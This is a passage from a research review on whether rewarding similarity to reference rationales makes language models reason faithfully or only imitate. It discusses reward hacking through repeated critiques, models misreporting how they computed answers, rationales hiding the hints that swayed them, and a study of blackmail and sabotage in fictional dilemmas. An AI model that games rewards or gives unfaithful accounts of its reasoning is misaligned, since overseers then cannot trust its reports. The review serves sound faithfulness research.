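| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554 |
| GRPO with embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Textbooks only | 1504 |
| Textbooks and SFT | 1485 |
| GRPO with a language model as judge | 1481 |
| Starting model | 1467 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means judges would prefer the embedding-trained model's explanation about 57% of the time, counting a tie as half. They would prefer it to the starting model's about 62% of the time. These improvements are modest but useful, and the judges were assessing more than similarity to the tutors' texts. SFT on the same explanations lowered the rating, which suggests that the similarity reward helped in a way that copying the references token by token did not.

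Training with embedding similarity, ROUGE-L or the language-model judge raised accuracy on the reasoning questions to about 0.58, from 0.465 for the starting model. Every GRPO run also rewarded correct answers, so the choice of explanation reward seems to have affected the model's explanations but not its accuracy. The reasoning questions come from a benchmark for the same entrance exam, although Pappone and colleagues describe them as a test of reasoning outside the training domain.

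The ratings measure plausibility, so they would rise in the same way if the model chose its answers exactly as before and only learned to justify them more clearly. Equal accuracy does not prove that this happened, because two models can be right equally often for different reasons. But it means this experiment provides no evidence that the model reaches its answers differently.

### More accurate answers about images

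Gulluk and Gevaert found that accuracy improved on questions about medical images. To make the references, two vision-language models proposed reasoning steps and DeepSeek-R1 discarded those it judged wrong, until a chain reached the correct answer. Gulluk and Gevaert trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these chains with SFT, then used GRPO, adding one reward at a time. The table gives mean accuracy over six datasets.

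| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.598 |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding format only | 0.594 |
| Format and correct answer | 0.659 |
| Format, correct answer and step similarity (DTW) | 0.689 |

The last two rows differ only in the similarity term, so they make an unusually clean comparison. Accuracy rose on all six datasets. The largest gain was 0.046, on two datasets, and the smallest was 0.011, within the reported margin of error. A different method of aligning the steps, borrowed from DNA sequence comparison, raised the mean only to 0.672, so the benefit depends a good deal on how the steps are aligned.

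One control result is a reason for caution, because reinforcement learning can evidently change these scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. When the reward covered only the format, accuracy on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, rose from 0.514 to 0.643. That reward carries no information about medicine or the answers, yet it produced a bigger gain on PathVQA than the later rewards did. On another dataset, it lowered accuracy by 0.1.

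The references do not always include the right steps. In one published example, the question is whether an abdominal scan shows a kidney. The reference lists the visible organs, explains where kidneys usually lie, and answers "No" without stating that no kidney is visible. A model could match this reference perfectly and still leave out the observation that answers the question.

Gulluk and Gevaert also report better scores on several text-similarity measures, but these compare final answers, not reasoning. Their results are therefore evidence about correctness, and they did not measure whether the reasoning steps affected the answer.

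Sinha and colleagues ran a similar comparison with charts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 6,000 questions from three datasets and tested it on three others with unfamiliar chart styles and harder questions. They added their rewards in three stages, with the similarity reward last. The table shows percent accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | EvoChart | ChartQAPro | ChartBench |
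|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.08 | 23.56 | 64.64 |
| GRPO: answer, format, length | 38.88 | 17.55 | 48.10 |
| Adding chart type and data table | 51.68 | 27.66 | 65.28 |
| Adding similarity | 53.36 | 28.38 | 68.32 |

On unfamiliar charts, the complete method beat SFT by 7.28, 4.82 and 3.68 points, which are the paper's headline gains. The similarity reward accounts for only part of them. Adding it improved accuracy by 1.68, 0.72 and 3.04 points, while the rewards for chart type and data table had already added between 10 and 17. Those two rewards check facts that have a correct value, so they are not similarity rewards in the sense used here.

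The smaller gains are also close to the noise. When Sinha and colleagues trained the complete method on three different samples of the data, its scores on EvoChart and ChartQAPro varied with standard deviations of 0.86 and 1.00. They also repeated the comparison with two other models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. Adding similarity helped in all six of those tests, but the gains ranged from 0.16 to 8.91 points, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

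Sinha and colleagues also measured something that bears on whether the model uses what it writes. Before reasoning, the model writes out the chart's data as a table. They scored the errors in these tables by adding the share of missing column headings to the share of wrong cells, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

| Dataset | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Table error before | Table error after |
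|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 52.72% | 78.68% | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| EvoChart | 29.60% | 53.36% | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| ChartQAPro | 15.80% | 28.38% | 0.72 | 1.05 |

The answers became much more accurate while the written tables became less accurate. If the model were taking its answers from its tables, worse tables should have led to worse answers. The model may still have used the tables, since the score counts every cell and the few cells that a question needs may have been right. But we would also expect this pattern if many answers came from the image instead of the table the model had written.

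### Whether a rationale helps another model

Sinha and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the rationales directly. They gave a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, the chart and question and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Then they added the smaller model's rationale and recorded the probability again:

information gain = log P(correct answer | chart, rationale) − log P(correct answer | chart).

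A positive value means the rationale made the larger model more confident in the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a gain of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. They averaged the values over responses that ended in a correct answer.

| Dataset | Complete method | SFT | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | −4.30 | −2.22 | −5.04 |
| ChartQA, human-written questions | +0.30 | +0.09 | −3.46 |
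| PlotQA | +3.66 | +1.13 | −2.25 |
| EvoChart | +0.02 | −6.82 | −9.13 |
| ChartQAPro | +2.41 | +1.75 | −0.04 |

The complete method did best on four of the five rows. On ChartQA it did worse than SFT, and its rationales cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 74, compared with 9 for SFT. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the larger model had partly memorized this widely used dataset, so a rationale could only hurt. When they repeated the test with a different 72-billion-parameter model, all the gains were positive, and the complete method came first on ChartQA and narrowly second on PlotQA. The ranking therefore depends at least partly on the scoring model.

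The larger model that scored the rationales in the main test had also written the references, with the correct answers in view. Training the small model to resemble those references may have produced text that was easy for the larger model in particular to process. The required format also ends with a step that derives the answer, so the larger model could become more confident from the last line alone.

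Even without these complications, information gain would measure how useful a rationale is to a different model. That is a more demanding test than one of style, but it does not test faithfulness. In the pencil example, models A and B print the same text, so both would get the same score. The accompanying human study does not test faithfulness either. Five volunteers compared rationales for five questions and mostly preferred the complete method's rationales on four of them.

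### Problems that no attempt solves

Deng and colleagues ran the main test of whether a graded score helps where an outcome reward fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on 1,000 difficult mathematics questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average score across four competition-level benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
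| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity reward for the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity reward for each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity for each step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

The outcome reward did not change the model's accuracy, as the argument predicts for problems the model can rarely solve. SFT on the full traces made the model much worse. The similarity reward improved it, and comparing one step at a time worked better than comparing whole solutions. Solutions did not get noticeably longer, so the improvement did not come simply from writing more.

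The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The seven scores published for the step-by-step method average 26.9, not the reported 27.6, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Much of the method's lead over the outcome reward comes from solving three more problems in total on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, competitions with 30 problems each, with a single attempt per problem. When Deng and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the step-by-step method was ahead by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 and slightly behind on AIME 2025 and the AMC 2023 competition.

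The method also relies on a filter that skips questions on which all attempts get nearly the same similarity score. Without the filter, the average was 24.7, about the same as with no training. The outcome-reward run had an equivalent filter, so the comparison is fair. However, a graded score evidently helps only when it differs enough between attempts for the model to learn from it.

The gains were larger in software engineering. Deng and colleagues trained a coding model on 5,000 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing bugs, treating each command as a step. Given the files that needed editing, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the issues in a standard benchmark, compared with 5.8% for the original model and 8.4% for a model that another team had trained by SFT. That team released its model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so the two trained models differ in training data as well as training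 method.

These experiments measured correct answers and working code, and did not measure faithfulness directly. Their most relevant feature is that they do not score the private monologue before each step. Training reinforces monologues that lead to better steps, which could encourage useful reasoning in them. But if the model would write the same step after any monologue, the reward cannot favor one monologue over another.

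Deng and colleagues also give examples in which the trained model plans a solution, changes course partway through, or checks its result, which they describe as more sophisticated reasoning. But an example of a written check shows that the check mattered only if there was an error to catch and evidence that the model changed its answer as a result.

### Reasons that carry over to new situations

A different kind of training provides evidence that training on reasons can teach a model something general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on examples in which an assistant avoided such actions reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also tended to discuss the ethical reasons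 for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well as a large set of examples resembling the test, and the model trained on the smaller dataset did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

This makes it harder to argue that models can learn only the surface of an explanation. But Kutasov and colleagues used SFT, not a similarity reward, and the "reasoning" in their examples was the explanation given to the user. They measured the model's behavior, not whether its stated reasons caused that behavior.

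### What the accuracy gains leave open

The similarity term usually raised accuracy by a few points when researchers isolated its effect. The gain was 3.0 points in medical imaging, 0.7 to 3.0 on unfamiliar charts with the main model, and about 2 to 3 in mathematics, depending on the average used. In the Italian exam study, the choice of similarity measure made no difference to accuracy. All four studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which should benefit most from help with hard problems. Larger models that already solve most of their training problems may gain less.

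These gains are reasonable evidence that references contain useful information and that a similarity reward can pass some of it on. They do not show whether the model learns to work through better written steps or absorbs the same knowledge and answers correctly whatever it writes. None of the four studies tested this by removing or altering the trained model's rationales. They also did not train on references taken from other questions, which would have kept the style and removed the relevant content.

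## The case that it teaches imitation

Language models can easily pick up the style of a reference without its content. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's outputs. The models learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Crowd workers rated them as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

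Later attempts at imitation went better, at least when the imitated text included long reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Seven of the eight models trained this way improved noticeably. On one benchmark, the trained models scored about as well as the originals would have if a perfect judge had picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. The training may therefore have mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

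Imitating reference rationales can evidently improve a model's answers, but the rationales it writes may still be mimicry. A similarity reward gives the model an incentive to mimic, which shows only that mimicry is possible. Experiments with gamed scores and corrupted references show that it happens, although mostly under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or in models that judge other models' responses.

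### Identical text earns identical reward

In the pencil problem, a similarity reward gives model A, which uses its working, the same score as model B, which ignores it. The average reward that a model earns on a question x shows how little training does to separate them:

average reward = sum over all z and a of π(z | x) × π(a | x, z) × R(z, a)

Here z is a rationale, a is an answer, π is the probability that the model writes each one, and R is the reward. Changing 48 to 58 shows what the model answers after an edited rationale z′. If the model almost never writes z′ on its own, π(z′ | x) is close to zero, and its answer after z′ barely affects the average. Training therefore barely rewards or penalizes, at least directly, the behavior that distinguishes model A from model B.

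When the models make mistakes in their working, the reward can favor model B, which ignores its working. Suppose both models write 58 in 5% of attempts, and the reward is similarity plus 1 for a correct answer. Both lose a little similarity on those attempts, but model A also answers 28 and loses the point for correctness, while model B still answers 18 and keeps it. Model B's average reward is therefore 0.05 higher.

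However, model B can exist only for problems that a model can solve without writing anything down. A language model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete internally. On a problem beyond that limit, a model that uses the intermediate results in its written steps will be right more often than one that does not. If the answer comes after the rationale and counts toward the reward, training that teaches the model to write the steps may also teach it to use them.

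This reply is weaker for problems that have become easy for a model, because it may have learned with practice to do the calculation internally. An outcome reward would then not specifically favor keeping the written step, but a similarity reward would keep reinforcing it, so the text could remain long after the model stopped using it. Causal tests are needed to find out how often this happens, since the argument from identical text shows only that the reward cannot prevent it.

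### When the reference describes another method

A reference rationale describes how its author solved a problem, but the model may have solved it differently. In the 12-minus-3 problem, a model might double both numbers first and then subtract 6 from 24. An accurate report, "12 times 2 is 24 and 24 minus 6 is 18", has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.45. A copy of the reference would score 1 even though it misdescribes the model's calculation. Adding a reward for correctness would not change this difference, since both rationales give the correct answer.

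Training of this kind would encourage reports like Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the one. The problem may be worse when the evidence is hard to put into words. A model might recognize an enlarged heart from a visual pattern that no radiologist's explanation mentions, but it would still earn more reward for giving an explanation like the radiologist's.

The model could instead change its method to fit its report. Once it has printed "12 minus 3 is 9", the 9 is in its context and only needs doubling. The report would be true if the model adopted the reference's method, which seems most likely where its old method was unreliable. If the old method already worked, the model could earn all of the extra reward by changing only the text. Deng, Gulluk, Pappone, Sinha and their colleagues did not test for this, so the argument gives a reason to expect misreporting but no measurement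 of it.

### References written from a known answer

Label-conditioned references have a further defect, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe as a mismatch between training and use. The teacher writes with both the question and the answer in view, but the student will have only the question. They measured how strongly the answer shapes a rationale in three ways:

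- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the rationale. It ignores words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model is about each next token of the rationale when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how far the rationale reduces the model's surprise at the answer, as a fraction of its surprise without the rationale.

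For trajectory anchoring, they compute the entropy H of the model's next-token predictions, a standard measure of uncertainty, and average the difference over the rationale:

trajectory anchoring = average of [H(next token, answer hidden) − H(next token, answer visible)]

A high value means that the answer guided the model as it wrote the text, even if no word of the answer appears there. Probabilistic anchoring is harder to interpret, because a sound derivation should also make its conclusion more predictable.

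Peng and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write rationales for chat questions whose known answers were complete written responses. They scaled the scores so that rationales written without the answer marked the low end and the answer itself, used in place of a rationale, marked the high end.

| How the model wrote the rationales | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
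| Answer visible, no special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Instruction not to reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger version of that instruction | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Abstract outline first, then the rationale | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it. Having the model write an outline first worked better, lowering all three scores even though the model could still see the answer at both stages. The outline lists steps by function, such as planning, inference or evaluation, with brief descriptions like "calculate the ratio" that leave out the values.

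They then fine-tuned other models on rationales from a much larger teacher. After training on ordinary label-conditioned rationales, an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. With outlines, the score fell to 40.0%, and fine-tuning the teacher to write better outlines raised it to 44.2%. Label conditioning probably does not explain the whole decline, because the training questions contained no comparable mathematics. The comparison also lacked a model trained on rationales written without the answer.

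A smaller experiment did include one. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, training on a teacher's ordinary reasoning gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for label-conditioned rationales and 48.2 for rationales with outlines. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8, 35.4 and 39.6. On these questions, showing the teacher the answer seems to have lowered scores by only a point or two, and adding outlines raised them above the scores for ordinary reasoning.

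*TraceForge* (2026) reports a more favorable result for coding. A generator and a critic write reasoning that fits another model's answers, in the style of the student's model family. The student performed better when trained on this reasoning than on the other model's original reasoning, with the same questions and answers. Label-conditioned references can therefore be good training material for accuracy, but neither study tested whether the student's answers depended on the reasoning it wrote.

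### Gaming the score

Some models have learned to raise a similarity score without reasoning better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write critiques of two responses and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. Even among leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques.

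To discourage this, Wang and colleagues added a reward for making the same points as human critics. Another language model extracted the main points from both sets of critiques and matched them. At first, the reward was recall, the share of the human critics' points that the model being trained also made. The models learned to write too many critiques, since each one was another chance to match a human point. Their reward rose while their performance on benchmarks fell.

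F1 discourages this because it also counts precision, the share of the model's points that match. If a human makes 3 points and a model makes 20, including those 3, recall is 1 but precision is 0.15, and F1 is 0.26. With this reward, the models behaved well at first, but late in long training runs they began repeating identical critiques. Their responses became extremely long and the reward for matching critiques rose implausibly, while the reward for choosing correctly declined.

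Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy as a match. Suppose the human made 2 points, and the model makes 1 that matches and 3 that do not. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model adds 5 more copies of the matching point, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. The reward required an F1 above 0.5, so the critique would now pass.

Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for how common the gaming was. They report that the most accurate scoring method in a test on 49 hand-labeled critiques was based on recall and agreed with 94% of the labels, compared with 86% for the F1 method they eventually used. A score can evidently be accurate on ordinary text and still fail once a model trains against it.

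Defenders of similarity rewards can reply that these are engineering faults that can be fixed. In the main experiments, adding the F1 reward improved both the critiques and the choices compared with an outcome reward alone. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a more general safeguard against repetition into the reward. They trained models to do simulated household chores and online shopping, where an attempt can take dozens of steps.

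Their method samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses the longest successful one as the reference for those that failed. A separate model scores the similarity between each failed step and each reference step. A failed step earns credit only if its similarity to a reference step passes a threshold and that reference step comes later than every one already credited. The amount of credit is

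credit = (similarity − λ) / (1 − λ), or 0 if that is negative,

where λ is a fixed baseline. Suppose the reference is A, B and a failed attempt goes A, A, A, B. Rewarding every match would give credit four times. Under this rule, if the method takes the steps in order, the first A and the B earn credit and the repeats earn nothing.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 93.7% of the household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the method that Xu and colleagues extended. Allowing repeated credit lowered the rate to 90.1%. The averages cover only three runs each, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 1.6, so the overall drop could be partly chance. The drop was much larger on tasks that involve placing two objects, from 90.9% to 77.8%.

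A failed attempt can earn credit without following the reference's order. Credit only moves forward through the reference, but the method considers the failed attempt's steps out of sequence, because taking them chronologically lowered the success rate to 90.4%. A reward for rationales would probably need chronological order, since reversing the steps of an argument can make it nonsense.

References taken from the model's own successful attempts also show a method that the model can carry out, which should reduce the incentive to misreport. But Xu and colleagues rewarded actions rather than explanations, and early trials on mathematics and code showed no clear improvement. They attribute this to a scoring model that could not reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one. Embeddings have similar trouble with digits and negation.

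The gaming that Wang and colleagues found is direct evidence that optimizing a similarity score can produce imitation without better reasoning. That gaming was easy to notice because it produced repeated lines, which a scorer would not find in a fluent rationale that the model never uses.

### References taken from the wrong problem

Researchers have also used SFT to train models on references taken from other problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a reference trace and a correct path. The trace came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell the algorithm considered or finished with, along with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal.

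Because A* follows exact rules, a program could replay any trace a model wrote and check whether every step was valid. Valmeekam and colleagues then made a second dataset by shuffling the traces among the mazes. Each trace still looked like a proper search, but of a different maze with a different start and goal. The table shows how often the models found a correct path.

| Training | Same type of maze | Unfamiliar cave-like mazes | Valid traces among correct answers, same type |
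|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% | n/a |
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Mazes with random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Mazes with random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

Training on irrelevant traces worked at least as well as training on correct ones in these tests, and far better than training on paths alone. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they usually solved it. They had learned to mimic the form of a search record and found the path in some other way.

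Valmeekam and colleagues then applied GRPO with no reward for valid traces. On mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, that share stayed near 98%. Reinforcement learning can therefore, but does not always, make the written reasoning worse while improving answers.

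Despite these results, the answers may still depend on writing a trace, because a long trace gives a model more tokens over which to compute, whatever the words say. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. In a smaller experiment, swapping some of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

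In a follow-up, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, an overlapping group (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to this effect. They trained 124-million-parameter models on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a marsh's animals. The quantities each answer depended on were known, so a program could check every step. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the tests included longer ones.

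| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The model trained on swapped traces averaged 82% because it did well on short problems. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. It had learned almost nothing useful about the longest problems, since always answering zero would score about 15%. This fits the reply to the argument from identical text. A model can print irrelevant reasoning when it can solve the problem internally, but it needs relevant steps on longer problems.

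However, those steps do not have to be a valid derivation. None of the traces from the model trained on 10% shuffled traces passed the check, yet it was as accurate as the model trained on correct traces. Even the model trained on correct traces gave an invalid trace with 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. More than half of these invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. The check is strict, since it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when that quantity has the same value as the right one.

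Puduppully and colleagues also examined the tendency of models trained on these problems to compute only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. When the training traces included unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps too. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the traces included calculations carried over from the original question. The apparent planning was at least partly a habit learned from the references. The researchers note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they did not measure faithfulness.

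### Structure and content

Mazes and artificial word problems are far from ordinary language, and the models in those experiments started with no knowledge of it. Li and colleagues ran similar tests with a capable 32-billion-parameter model. They damaged 4,618 correct rationales from the reasoning model QwQ in various ways and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

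| Training rationales | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| No phrases such as "wait" or "let me think again" | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
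| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Moderate damage to the content had little effect, whereas breaking the order and connection of the steps removed the whole benefit or did further harm. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content mostly does not. The random-digit result shows a limit to that conclusion. A rationale with some wrong numbers still explains the method in words, but one with no reliable numbers teaches the model to print random digits, probably in its answers too.

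"Structure" here includes not just style but whether each step follows from the one before, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. The phrases that make a rationale sound thoughtful were almost dispensable, which suggests that models benefited from something other than the style of intact rationales.

Training on damaged rationales produced clear mimicry. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, it announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the model used 45 times as many of these phrases as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy was lower, at 53.5%. A reward for similarity to such rationales would have reinforced all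 of this behavior.

The experiments agree more than they first appear to. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped in whole traces from other mazes, so each trace remained coherent. Li and colleagues mixed steps from different problems within a rationale, which made it incoherent. Models seem to learn more from coherent reasoning than from incoherent reasoning. But Puduppully and colleagues' swapped traces were also coherent, and the models still failed on long problems, so coherence is not enough when an answer depends on many steps.

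If references mainly teach a format, a model might learn the reasoning itself another way. Misra, Vinod and Dai tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), using a 1-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics problems. They inserted realistic errors into the worked solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through the later steps. They fine-tuned the model on 361 versions of the data and then ran GRPO on the original problems.

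Their accuracy figures count a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right. After SFT alone, average accuracy was 43.6% with correct solutions and 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% in both cases. When SFT used only eight three-line examples with false arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26, accuracy after GRPO was 69.3%, compared with 35.0% when SFT was skipped.

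In this setting, the references gave GRPO a layout to build on, but their mathematical content made little difference to the final result. The comparison between small sets of examples is noisy, since eight examples with correct arithmetic led to only 60.9%. Misra and colleagues also tested one small model on easy problems, where GRPO could find correct solutions by trial and error. On problems that no attempt solves, such as those Deng and colleagues chose for their step-by-step reward, the content of a reference may be the only information about how to proceed.

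## Which tests can tell a faithful rationale from a good imitation

A score based only on the text cannot tell model A from model B in the pencil problem. This rules out ROUGE-L and other counts of shared words, as well as BERTScore, which uses contextual embeddings to match each word with the most similar word in the reference. It also rules out checking whether a rationale entails the reference and asking people or other models to rate its quality.

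Mohammadi and colleagues used the last two of these, entailment and a larger model's ratings, to measure what they called faithfulness. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school mathematics, using either GRPO or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two given responses. The table gives results on 200 test questions for the smallest and largest models.

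| Training and model size | Accuracy | Entails the reference | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.250 | 0.476 | 0.120 |
| GRPO, 14 billion | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.748 |
| DPO, 1.5 billion | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| DPO, 14 billion | 0.740 | 0.314 | 0.576 |

Under GRPO, the largest model was three times as accurate as the smallest, but its entailment score was only 0.015 higher. The smallest model got three-quarters of the questions wrong, so the entailment score seems to measure something other than sound reasoning. The judge's ratings rose with accuracy, as we would expect when its instructions mention correctness.

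Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO tends to make larger models' reasoning reflect their decision process more faithfully, but neither score measured that process. The results also provide little evidence about similarity rewards, because GRPO rewarded the format, the answer and consistent numbers in the working, not similarity to a reference rationale. The paper doesn't give scores for the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether training raised either score.

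More informative tests change the question or the rationale and record how the model responds.

### Planting a hint

In a planted-hint test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful rationale should mention the hint. This test is attractive because the experimenter knows one cause of the answer in advance.

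*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts changed models' answers, but the models' rationales didn't mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when hints changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. Young also scored the same rationales with a keyword search, sending any rationale without a match to a panel of three other models. The table shows the rates for the five hints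 that added text to the question.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

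The scoring method matters. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Young asked the judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The wording of the hint probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The percentages therefore mean little on their own, but a researcher could still use the same hints and judge to compare a model before and after training.

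The researcher would also have to decide which text to test. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned hints in their thinking about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in its thinking 93% of the time and never in its final answers. Pappone and colleagues' similarity reward applied only to the explanation meant for the student, so testing the thinking block could give a very different result from testing that explanation.

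*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects that hint tests become uninformative as models stop following hints. Young's results suggest that open models still follow them. They adopted the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of trials on average.

A model can also switch answers by chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected cases in which a model got a question wrong, then answered correctly after a hint without mentioning it. When they asked these questions again without the hint, the model got 59% of them right. Young reduced this problem by having models always pick the most likely next token, but many experiments sample answers randomly.

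A more basic objection is that a rationale can omit a hint and still be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation in words compresses a much larger computation, so an omission may show only that the rationale is incomplete. In their experiments on three small models, the standard hint test marked at least 80% of rationales as unfaithful for every type of hint. Replacing those rationales with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases in one setting, so the rationales had evidently affected the answers without mentioning the hint.

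Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how often at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with a professor's hint, this estimate approached 90% at k = 16. They take this as evidence of incompleteness, but a low rate of disclosure can produce a similar result. If a model mentions the hint in a random 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is about 89%, yet someone who reads a single response would usually see no mention of the hint.

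Their best evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can act. For the hinted answer h, they compute

direct effect = P(h | question with hint, original rationale) − P(h | question, original rationale)

indirect effect = P(h | question, rationale written after the hint) − P(h | question, original rationale).

The indirect effect measures the effect of the new rationale when the hint is no longer present. With the professor's hint, it differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the rationales did not mention the hint. The rationales therefore probably affected the answers rather than merely accompanying them. The judge used to detect mentions missed about two-thirds of them, but the conclusions did not change when the earlier comparisons were repeated on rationales that contained no words from the hint.

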